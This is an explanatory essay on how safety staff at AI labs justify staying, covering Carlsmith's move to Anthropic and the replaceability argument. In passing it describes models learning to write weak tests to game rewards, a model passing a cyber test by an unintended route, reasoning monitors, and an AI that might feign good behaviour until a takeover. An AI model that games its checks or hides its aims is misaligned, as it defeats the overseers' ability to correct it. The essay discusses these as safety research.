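# How safety staff at AI companies justify staying: sound reasons, cognitive dissonance and motivated reasoning

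## Safety staff at frontier AI companies and the conflict they face

Frontier AI companies, often called labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each employs safety staff to reduce the harm that AI systems could do, and some of these people believe the technology could kill everyone. They say they stay because someone else would take the job, a less careful company would take the lead, or they can do more from inside. These reasons may well be right, but people who needed to feel all right about staying would be likely to give roughly the same ones, and outsiders can have trouble telling the difference.

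### What safety staff do, and why the same company pays for both kinds of work

Much of the work is research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when they can't check everything it does. Rohin Shah leads the team at Google DeepMind that works on this for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do). Shah described the job in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They build monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out while it works and pass anything suspicious to a human. They also want the company to treat its own AI agents as possibly hostile insiders. Each agent would have its own identity and a short list of permissions,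 and every further permission it requests would need a written justification.

Some of this depends on judgement. In one cybersecurity test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal by an easier route than the testers intended, which left it unclear whether the model had the dangerous skill they were testing for. Experts thought it could probably have managed the harder route too, so the team counted the attempt as evidence that it did.

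Capabilities work, by contrast, makes AI systems able to do more. A clear example is research on pretraining, the first big stage of training, in which a model picks up most of what it knows. The two kinds of work differ mainly in their aim. Their techniques overlap a great deal, and Shah says the sort of alignment research he favours looks "very, very, very similar to capabilities research".

One of his team's own results is a good example. If developers reward a model only for code that passes its tests, and the model also writes the tests, it can learn to write feeble ones. The team graded the two steps separately, so that bad tests never earned the model anything later on. That took away the incentive to cheat, even in cases where the human grader would not have noticed the cheating. It is plainly a safety result. But Shah also guesses that at present the method would make models more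 capable overall, because feedback on each step teaches more than a single grade at the end. (The paper did not test this, and the method needs a lot more human effort.)

One employer pays for both partly because a company can't sell a model that ignores instructions or helps people build weapons. Shah describes safety as one of perhaps a hundred constraints that a model like Gemini has to satisfy at once, along with speed and the number of languages it supports. Conviction is another reason. DeepMind had an AGI safety team well before Shah joined, and he points out that the company didn't need to spend that money. Reputation also matters. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has pitched itself as the more safety-minded company ever since its founders left OpenAI in 2021.

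Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. They argue that more powerful models also follow users' intentions better most of the time. That may be true, but it doesn't address safety staff's worry that the rarer failures of a more powerful model can do more damage.

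All this makes it hard for a safety researcher to say "I only do the safety part". Shah describes the safety report that Google DeepMind publishes with a new model as a formal determination that the model is safe to release, so writing it helps the product launch. His team has an advisory role and cannot stop a release on its own. Shah can take an objection to his manager, who can recommend against a launch, but Google's chief executive can overrule them. Shah dislikes seeing safety staff as adversaries who need a veto, and sees his job as giving decision makers the right information.

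### What staff said in public in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Two senior safety researchers who still worked there replied that the warning was right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (reproduced in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. The British radio station Gaydio quotes him as calling the risk from present models "low"; he was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

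Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, and adds that almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Both points are fair, but being uncertain about the number does little to make the risk more acceptable.

A person who says 10 percent because nobody knows how to calculate the real figure still has to decide whether to take the risk. The estimate is also not unusual. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger was answering a different question, so the comparison is loose.

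Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, also wrote a thread in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years, and that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one insider's impression, but if he is right, it counts against the simplest cynical explanation, that the people with the most to gain from a company talk themselves into thinking its product is safe. It doesn't rule out subtler ones, because worried people can still reason badly about what to do. Senior employees may be more concerned because they see more of the unreleased models, or because concern led them to found or join the company.

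Marks also said that companies carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing developers who would be less responsible. He himself worked at Anthropic because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely.

People at OpenAI said similar things. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team, also writing in a personal capacity, said the industry needed to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, is not on its safety staff but holds a similar view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, joined its nonprofit's board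 and safety committee in the same week. He did so despite saying, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on a path to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

Google DeepMind differs from the other companies, at least in tone. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, and Wiblin, who recorded an interview with him months before September, presents this as a minority view among people who work on AI safety. Shah's manager, Anca Dragan, did sign "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement in which more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). People can sign such a request without thinking extinction is likely, so the signatures are weak evidence of anyone's estimate.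 But in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous. Nearly a quarter preferred not to be identified, even though in several cases their own chief executives or chief scientists had signed.

### Three propositions that sit badly together

A safety researcher who accepts something like Hubinger's estimate believes the following:

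1. This work may end in catastrophe.
2. I help the organisation that does it.
3. I am a decent and careful person.

Strictly speaking, these conflict only if we also assume that a decent and careful person does not help with work that may end in catastrophe. This assumption usually goes unstated, but most people accept something like it. Much of the argument about staying is about whether the assumption has exceptions, and whether a job in AI safety is one of them.

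The most obvious way to resolve the conflict is to leave, which makes the second proposition false from then on. Leaving doesn't by itself change the first, because the company continues to operate. Whether the world is safer depends on who takes over the job and what the departing employee does next.

Someone can also stay but change their work, for instance by moving from pretraining to safety research. This weakens the second proposition but does not remove it, because safety research can improve the product and safety testing helps to get it released.

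A third possibility is to lower one's estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can do the job with a clear conscience. Shah's position comes closest to this, although holding a low estimate is different from having lowered it to feel better, and he gives arguments that anyone can check. One is that developers train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month at most. He would therefore expect training to produce systems that cheat to score well within that period, but not, by default, systems with the long-term ambitions that would make taking over the world useful. Whether this argument is right depends on facts about training, regardless of who pays him. He says he draws little reassurance from the good behaviour of current models, because the problems that originally worried him arise only once AI is superhuman.

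The last way to resolve the conflict is to add a belief that justifies staying. Hubinger and Marks publicly stated the first proposition without softening it, and kept their jobs. If they have resolved the conflict at all, they must have added such a belief. Marks says his is the hope that his work lowers the chance of the worst outcomes.

That is a hope about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person does something and what would have happened otherwise. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in a model that a colleague would have found a week later, her counterfactual impact is one week's warning, however much credit she gets in her performance review. That warning might be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what happens during the week.

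(There is a fifth option, giving up the third proposition and deciding that one is not so decent after all. People do sometimes say this about themselves. It makes a poor basis for getting up in the morning.)

### Whether a reason is good, and whether it is what moves the person

A belief added to justify staying can be true without being why anyone stays. It is easy to confuse whether a reason is good with whether it is operative. A reason is good if its premises are true and support staying. It is operative if it actually moves the person, so that they would seriously consider leaving if they came to think it false.

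Two researchers at the same company might both justify staying by saying that their replacements would be less careful. Even if this is true in both cases and is a good reason to stay, only the first may be staying because of it. If they learned that equally careful candidates were waiting, the first would start looking for another job, while the second would feel briefly uncomfortable and then find a different argument for staying. Someone can also sincerely rely on a bad argument, and would drop it at once if they saw the flaw.

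The second researcher is rationalising, which means giving a reason for a choice made on other grounds. The reason may still be a good one. In motivated reasoning, a related process, the conclusion a person wants shapes how they think. For example, they may check unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. A motivated reasoner need not be lying and is usually unaware of doing it.

Pointing to a safety employee's salary does not refute their argument for staying, but even a sound argument may not be what motivates them to stay. Likewise, someone who resigns may have excellent reasons but be moved mostly by exhaustion or a wish to avoid complicity, and a critic may be right about the companies and also enjoy being angry at them.

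An outsider can't tell which reasons actually motivate Hubinger, Marks or Shah, because what they write and do fits several motives equally well. Some critics took the September statements for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, suspected a quasi-religious belief in salvation through technology, though he said he was guessing. He also wrote that the Anthropic researchers had declared "no interest in stopping", but in the thread he quotes from, Marks says that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that he signed the July statement for that reason. If a careful reader can misread a position Marks stated openly, outsiders surely can't determine his hidden motives.

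Researchers can, however, test claims about groups. Shah himself made one when he told 80,000 Hours that he wants outside auditors to examine the companies, partly because they would be free of the biases he expects in people who work there.

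## The reasons safety staff give for staying

Marks mentioned his reason for staying only in passing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), and included most of the arguments against it.

Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote long reports on how AI systems might come to seek power. He was leaving to help write the spec, or constitution, that sets out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its AI model Claude. He hadn't started yet, so he was giving reasons for joining. Someone who stays can give the same reasons, but by then has some evidence about whether they hold up.

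### Why Carlsmith joined

His view of the risk is close to Hubinger's. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that, and says everyone who works there "should face this fact directly". He also believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

He also doesn't think any company has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising one he could find, and doing so made him more pessimistic. He sums up the plan as getting lucky or getting the AIs to solve the problem for us. Getting lucky would mean that controlling superintelligence doesn't require big scientific advances quickly. Otherwise, people would have to hand much of the research to AIs that are not yet superintelligent, whose results they would struggle to check. Some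 of those AIs might be working against them, and people couldn't learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most.

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence now is that someone else will build it anyway. He doesn't think the benefits people often cite in defense of AI companies, such as new medicines and economic growth, currently justify the risk. He suspects that even a completely selfish person would do better to wait at least a few years while safety research catches up. He supports global, enforceable limits that would remove the justification that someone else will build it. Without such limits, he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own, partly because some rivals would race ahead regardless.

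Most of this could be given as a reason to resign, but Carlsmith also judges that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, meaning on average across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Frontier companies are well placed to set good industry practice, publish alignment research, demonstrate alarming behaviour in their models and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He thinks this outweighs Anthropic's contribution to race dynamics, the pressure on each company to move faster because its rivals do. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

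He then qualifies this heavily. He says a fair version of the thought experiment has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He is wary of any story in which the company does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He is also less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is good for the world.

He says the question is "not, for me, a decisive crux", meaning that a different answer would not by itself change his decision. He asks instead whether his own work there would do good. He accepts that people who join a harmful organisation should, to a first approximation, expect to strengthen whatever it does. But a particular job can have the opposite effect, and he knows people who do safety work at places he considers more likely to be harmful than Anthropic and who seem to him to be acting rightly. He feels the same about Hubinger and another Anthropic safety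 researcher, Ethan Perez.

He claims only that, if this intuition is reliable, "the company is harmful, so don't work there" is not a complete argument. This modest claim is probably right, but it is weak support for taking any particular job, especially since some of the people he has in mind were about to become his colleagues.

A lot depends on the job itself. Carlsmith raises a serious objection to his own work on the spec: most of the extinction risk may come from AIs that disobey their spec, and a better spec does nothing about those. Writing "do not take over the world" is easy, but getting a powerful AI to comply is hard. He gives this objection some weight, but replies that an AI could also follow its instructions and still cause a disaster, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He adds that a lot of behaviour falls between obeying and disobeying, and that the spec could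 matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to grab power. He also thinks his background suits him unusually well to the work.

These replies show that the job could be valuable, but not that it is more valuable than whatever else Carlsmith might do. He says much of his uncertainty is about this comparison, and that he won't go into the details. He is entitled to keep them private, but the post therefore leaves out the comparison that matters most by his own test.

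### The objections he answers

Carlsmith writes a lot in public and worried that the job would restrict what he could say, so he settled the rules before accepting. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He still expects some friction from social pressure, confidential information and being busy. This is his most solid reply, because outsiders can check part of it. His forum profile lists a talk on AI safety in December 2025 and a long essay the following January, though outsiders can't see what he decided not to write.

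He also worries that working at the company will distort his views. He published his main beliefs before joining and plans to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic, but he won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. He wants to stay financially comfortable with leaving, although he has decided to accept equity for now. Readers can use his public record to compare his later views with his earlier ones, but they will still have to work out whether evidence or working at Anthropic caused any change.

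Another objection is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people working on AI safety. This could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the field too exposed if Anthropic goes wrong. Carlsmith thinks the worry is real. He mentions the advantage of having like-minded colleagues, but says he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

His joining could also look like an endorsement. He admits that it partly is one, because he would feel less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors, but he also lists his disagreements. He thinks he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee, and he might push harder for regulation. He thinks the secret non-disparagement agreements that Anthropic used to have were bad. If the company promised early investors that it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities and then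 broke that promise, he would trust its safety commitments less. This list will help people who read the post, but most people will only hear that another well-known safety researcher has joined Anthropic.

Finally, some people think the priority is to restrain AI companies, and that outsiders can do this best because the companies have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith replies that restraint mostly provides time, and someone has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that a company can support restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks nobody should work inside the companies, but it doesn't settle how many people should.

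### When he would leave

Carlsmith says he would see a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from doing roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants. If he concludes that working at Anthropic is a mistake, he hopes he will simply admit that he "messed up" and leave. He thinks he is most likely to leave for better work elsewhere, and less likely to leave over the ethics of working at a company that develops advanced AI.

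An exit condition, strictly defined, is an event, written down in advance, that would make a person leave. The point about public writing comes close to this, but concluding that the job is a mistake does not, because he doesn't say in the post what would lead him to that conclusion. His test also makes bad news about Anthropic less likely to settle whether he should leave, because if the company became more reckless, someone could argue that it needed careful people even more.

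Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. His doubt seems reasonable, given that the subtitle of *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (Wong, 2026), an article in *The Atlantic*, describes the company as unable to "quite bring itself to slow down". Michael Dickens, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked Carlsmith what conditions would make dropping out a good idea. It was the most popular comment there, but Carlsmith didn't answer it on that forum.

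Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and now also works at Anthropic, goes a little further in an interview passage quoted in the LessWrong comments on Carlsmith's post. If he ran an AI company and its AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would say "I don't want to be a part of this." In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether governments and rivals would take it seriously or laugh and carry on. He doesn't think he can name in advance a test result that would settle the question. This is reasonable, but Karnofsky points out elsewhere in the interview that an AI planning a takeover might do best to behave perfectly until it was too late to stop it, so the concrete signs might never appear.

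### The accusation of rationalising

Commenting on Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg Colbourn wrote that it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", yet reached the opposite conclusion. He quoted a long series of passages in support, and said Carlsmith seemed to be struggling to justify a job he already knew "deep down" to be unconscionable. Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith more likely just disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the objections were relative to the answers. Chappell, who said he had no personal stake in the matter, was inclined to side with Carlsmith.

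Colbourn claims that Carlsmith's answers are weaker than the objections, and also makes a claim about what Carlsmith knows deep down. Readers can judge the first claim from the post itself, but the copied passages are poor evidence for the second. Anyone who thinks honestly about a hard decision will end up with a long list of points against it, and a person deceiving himself would find it easier to leave them out. But listing the objections can also make someone feel so honest that they stop asking whether they have answered them. Colbourn was puzzled that 16 readers had marked disagreement with his comment and only 3 had marked agreement, when Carlsmith's post had also drawn more disagreement than agreement. Another reader, Michael_PJ, explained that people could disagree with the post without accepting that Carlsmith was rationalising something immoral.

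Colbourn later made a better point, suggesting that Carlsmith could have a large impact as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator working for an international treaty on AI. He was wrong to say that Carlsmith "completely ignores" the option of opposing the companies, because the post discusses working for restraint from outside. But Carlsmith discusses it as a question about safety-minded people in general, and doesn't say why he in particular would do more good by helping to write a spec. Another commenter noted that career decisions depend on things observers rarely know, such as how well someone fits a team and how motivated they would be. That is true, but it means readers have to take an important part of the argument on trust.

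Someone also posted an AI-generated review of the essay that makes the accusation more carefully. It suggests that many worried researchers might converge on similar justifications for joining labs because each of them is rationalising. Researchers could in principle look for this pattern, but people would also converge on the same reasons if the reasons were good.

### What other insiders say

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky scored humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10, but thought there was a roughly even chance of things going well even if people remained reckless. He described three ways in which a company with leading models can reduce the risk:

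- It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, such as filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help.
- It can gain a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit, which pushes rivals to compete on responsibility too.
- It can study how its models behave in testing and in use, and tell the world what it finds.

Karnofsky compares the first of these to Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Many campaigners had been handing out leaflets about veganism or hoping for a ban on factory farming. The foundation instead funded people who pressed companies to sell only cage-free eggs, and sometimes ten protesters were enough to get a pledge. Karnofsky estimates that companies have kept perhaps half or more of these pledges, and he calls this work the foundation's most successful programme. He says the goal was to improve the situation, even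 if it still wasn't good.

The comparison supports only part of Karnofsky's case, because the protesters didn't work for the egg producers. It shows that outside pressure can move a company when the change places little burden on it. Karnofsky argues that someone first has to work out which changes those are, and that people who build the models are well placed to do so. He also says the risk can't become really low without government policy.

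He acknowledges that because he is married to Anthropic's president, nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked, so he gave up less independence by joining than most people would. He doesn't think everyone who cares about AI safety should work there. A few years earlier he wasn't sure that a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. He thinks Anthropic now does both, though he warns that "this may not last".

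The most detailed recent statement by someone at OpenAI is from a director, Christiano (2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he estimates a 4 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He says he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion" by slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence and helping to build common safety standards. He describes his joining as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and wants people to judge AI developers by what outsiders can verify.

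One commenter noted that Christiano's new role had led him to write in a softer tone. Another thought it could be a fair trade for some people to give up speaking freely in order to argue for good sense inside OpenAI and similar places, while others stayed independent. Carlsmith tried to avoid that trade, but not everyone will be able to negotiate the terms he did.

Shah's low estimate of the risk makes his position at Google DeepMind easier to defend, but he too hopes to have influence from inside.

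### Claims about the world and preferences

Most of these reasons depend on claims that could be false. The table lists what would have to be true for each reason to support staying.

| Reason | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Replaceability | Much the same work would go ahead without this person |
| A better company in the lead | The company is more careful than its rivals, and its being ahead changes the outcome |
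| Influence from inside | The company acts differently because of its safety staff |
| Access to frontier models | Some useful research needs models or data that outsiders can't get |
| Learning | Insiders find out things that outsiders can't, and put them to use |
| Money to donate | The donations actually happen, and do enough good to outweigh any harm from the job |
| Interest in the work | Only that the person enjoys it |

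Public arguments rely mostly on the first three reasons. Each can take different forms, and replaceability can refer to one employee, a company or a whole group. Karnofsky applies it to a group, and thinks that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the overall result would be worse. In a resignation post quoted by Nolan, Coxon challenges researchers who keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", which is an even broader claim about the technology. Carlsmith uses the broad version to explain why anyone might build superintelligence, but he says he is especially suited to his own job, which is close to the opposite of saying that someone else would do it equally well.

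A person can believe that the harm would happen without them but the good would not. Both may be true, for example if a company can easily hire more engineers but struggles to find good safety researchers. But they are separate claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

Access to frontier models clearly has some merit as a reason to stay, since it's hard to study a model one can't use. Nolan reports that people at both Anthropic and OpenAI have a more ambitious hope, that more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe. If that is right, staying close to the best models matters a great deal, but otherwise the companies are making the safety problem harder while they wait for help with it.

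Learning is a better reason for joining than for staying. Carlsmith says it plays an important role in his case for trying the job, and that he expects to learn a lot even if he later leaves. But this reason should weaken with time, because someone who has worked at a company for several years probably already knows what it is like.

Financial reasons for staying involve both facts and preferences. In the LessWrong comments, one Anthropic employee says they have made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity. Carlsmith also mentions donations, along with freedom, security, helping his family and perhaps having children, and says he gives weight to both altruistic and other values. Wanting these things isn't a mistake and can explain why someone takes a well-paid job, but it doesn't show that the job makes the world safer.

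The same goes for finding the work interesting. Carlsmith calls the design of Claude's character a technical and philosophical challenge without precedent in human history, which must appeal to a philosopher. He also says that part of him felt heavy about starting. Karnofsky advises people to look for jobs at organisations whose mission excites them, and to go by personal fit when estimates of impact are noisy. This is sensible, since people tend to do better work when they like it. But estimates of impact in AI safety are nearly always noisy, so anyone who follows this advice will often choose by preference, even if most of the reasons they give are about the world.

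## "If I leave, someone else will do the job": the replaceability argument

Replaceability is the easiest of these reasons to quantify. A safety researcher who uses it argues that her presence adds little to the danger, because the company would fill her post and carry on much as before. How far this justifies staying depends on whether the company would find a replacement and what that person would do differently.

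### The arithmetic

The usual example is a doctor. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill, a philosopher and cofounder of 80,000 Hours, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week working for a charity in a poor country. Plenty of people want the job, so if Sophie turns it down, the charity will hire someone slightly worse who saves nine. If she takes it, she will save ten people a week herself, but only one more than her replacement would have saved.

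The other doctor doesn't vanish, though. If Sophie takes the job, that doctor works somewhere else, and any good done there belongs in the sum:

effect of taking the job = own output − replacement's output + what the displaced person does elsewhere

If the displaced doctor goes to a hospital and saves three people a week who would otherwise have died, Sophie's effect rises from one life a week to four. To decide whether to take the job, she also has to subtract the good she could do elsewhere, which is the comparison Carlsmith kept private. The same calculation applies to someone thinking of leaving a job, except that the displaced person is whoever the company would hire next.

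Even this is too simple, as MacAskill's cofounder Benjamin Todd argued in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). The displaced doctor probably takes the hospital job from a third doctor, who takes a job from a fourth. Todd called this the Iteration Effect and proposed adding up the changes along the whole chain. The chain ends when somebody takes a post that would have stayed empty, or gives up on medicine.

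*Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the people in the chain may also want different things. Suppose the runner-up for a safety job at Anthropic would study AI safety at a university if she didn't get it. Someone who takes the job ahead of her then gives the university one more safety researcher. If she would instead work on an online shop's recommendations, the gain is slightly better recommendations.

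### Why replacement is rarely complete

The online glossary Effective Altruism Concepts notes that economists usually approach replacement through elasticities. The supply elasticity of labour is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity is the percentage change in the number of workers employers want for the same pay rise, and it is negative because employers want fewer workers when pay is higher.

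Suppose 1,000 people do some kind of work, both elasticities are 1 in size, and one person quits for reasons unrelated to pay. Employers still want 1,000 workers but can only get 999 at the current pay, so pay rises. A rise of 0.05 percent attracts half a worker and reduces the number employers want by half a worker, so employment settles at 999.5. Over many such departures, about half the lost workers would be replaced.

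It works the same way in reverse. When one more worker becomes available, employment rises by this fraction:

|demand elasticity| / (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|)

The bars mean that the minus sign is ignored. With both elasticities at 1, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or a half. The other half of a worker moves into other jobs, and the work they do there is the last term in Sophie's sum.

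Senior safety researchers are probably harder to replace than this, because higher pay can't quickly produce people with ten years' experience in a field that barely existed ten years ago. If their supply elasticity is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is still 1 in size, the fraction is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so one departure shrinks the field by about nine-tenths of a researcher. But if a company has a nearly fixed number of junior posts and a long queue of good applicants, the elasticities might be 0.1 for demand and 2 for supply. The fraction would then be about 0.05, so one person turning down a job would barely reduce the number of researchers.

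These elasticities are invented, and real ones would depend on the speciality and on how long the market has had to adjust. Unlike Sophie's sum, the formula also treats workers as interchangeable, so it leaves out the loss when a company replaces an excellent team leader with a mediocre one.

### How 80,000 Hours came to regret the argument

MacAskill used Sophie's case to argue that many graduates would do more good by earning a lot and giving much of it away. If Sophie turned down the charity job, someone else would take it and do most of the good she would have done. But whoever took the well-paid job in her place would probably donate very little, so nearly all the good her donations did would not have happened without her.

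MacAskill then extended this argument to jobs many people consider wrong, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. If Sophie refuses the job, the company hires another engineer and emits at least as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts, nobody is worse off and the people she donates to are better off. He didn't extend the argument to working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, because he thought a morally sensitive person was very unlikely to be able to do such a job, and that trying would discredit the idea of giving.

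Sophie does better than her replacement at the charity because employers tend to pick the best candidate. But petrochemical companies do too, and a better engineer may well help the company produce more. MacAskill replies that Sophie cares about the harm and might find ways to reduce it. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. The reply works well for Schindler, but a worried AI researcher would find it hard to copy him, because that would mean doing bad work on purpose while colleagues review it.

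80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) later apologised. It conceded that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. People had then misused the argument, some by ignoring the harm a job would do because someone else would do the job anyway, and others by turning down valuable work for the same reason. The author worried that this had put people off jobs at good organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

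In its retraction, 80,000 Hours still held that replacement reduces a person's effect, but denied that anyone usually knows by how much. An employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary, or the next candidate may be much worse. Even if replacement cancels half the effect of someone doing a lot of harm, the remaining harm is still large. 80,000 Hours therefore advised people either to investigate the particular job, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, or to rely on other considerations. This advice seems right, and it means that people can rarely justify saying "I'd be replaced" without having looked into it.

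### George the chemist

Even if a replacement would do the same work, it may still be wrong to take the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised this problem in 1973 with a story about George, a chemist who needs work and has a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably advance the research faster.

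A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, will tell George to take the job. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the threat to George's integrity. George would have to spend his working life on something he deeply opposes, and Williams argued that a person can't treat their own deepest convictions as just one more item in a calculation. This argument doesn't show that refusing would make the world safer, and in the story it wouldn't.

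George is most like a worried capabilities researcher, because he can only help by being less keen on the work than his replacement. Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, makes a similar point in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. ("EAs" are effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.) Eevee thought it morally wrong for engineers with good alternatives to choose capabilities work, but would still rather have worried engineers in those jobs than unworried ones. However, a worried engineer is only better than his replacement if the worry affects his work. Søren Elverlin replied that he had met an Anthropic developer who put the chance of doom at 50 percent, worked on capabilities, and didn't seem to have thought much about safety, though he was describing a single conversation at a party.

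MacAskill answers Williams by asking what George's conviction is based on. Friedrich Engels hated capitalism and his job at a capitalist firm, but he kept the job to pay for Karl Marx's research. Few people would say that Engels lacked integrity. By the same reasoning, a researcher who avoids AI companies only because she thinks working there makes extinction more likely should change her mind if it turns out to make extinction less likely. But some people object to building superintelligence in the way a pacifist objects to killing, and evidence that working there makes extinction less likely wouldn't answer their objection.

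Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate, which is too little for any villager to notice, but together they leave the whole village hungry. The example is a good reply to someone who says their share of the harm is too small to matter. It doesn't answer the replacement argument, because if another bandit would take the place of anyone who stayed at home, the villagers would lose just as much food. Glover was also suspicious of people who would let an evil happen as long as they weren't the ones doing it, since they can seem to care more about keeping their own hands clean than about the victims.

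Other philosophers think that taking part in a harmful act can be wrong even when it changes nothing. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made a noticeable difference. He argues that the crews were still accountable, because each of them intentionally joined in what they did together. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

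How far safety staff are complicit depends on what they are taking part in. Someone who writes the safety report for a new model is helping to release it, but she is also helping to stop it from hurting people, like a medic serving in a war he opposes. The charge of complicity therefore has some force, but I doubt that any plausible version of it would require her to leave whatever the stakes.

Williams allowed for this. In another of his stories, a traveller called Jim can save 19 prisoners by shooting a twentieth, who will die in any case. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot him. Safety staff who believe their work could help prevent extinction claim a far larger benefit than Jim's, though a much less certain one.

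### What people do when someone else would do it anyway

Economists have tested how people use this excuse, mostly in experiments involving money and mice. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) recounts a 2013 experiment in which Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants €10 to let a healthy young mouse die. When people decided alone, 45.9 percent took the money. In a market where buyers and sellers bargained and each sale killed a mouse, the figure was 75.9 percent.

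The people in the market decided repeatedly, while the people on their own decided only once, so the gap between the two groups may not show that markets wear down people's morals. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the gap, added the missing comparisons, and concluded that the repetition had caused it. The market was also a poor test of replaceability, because a trader who held back could often prevent a sale.

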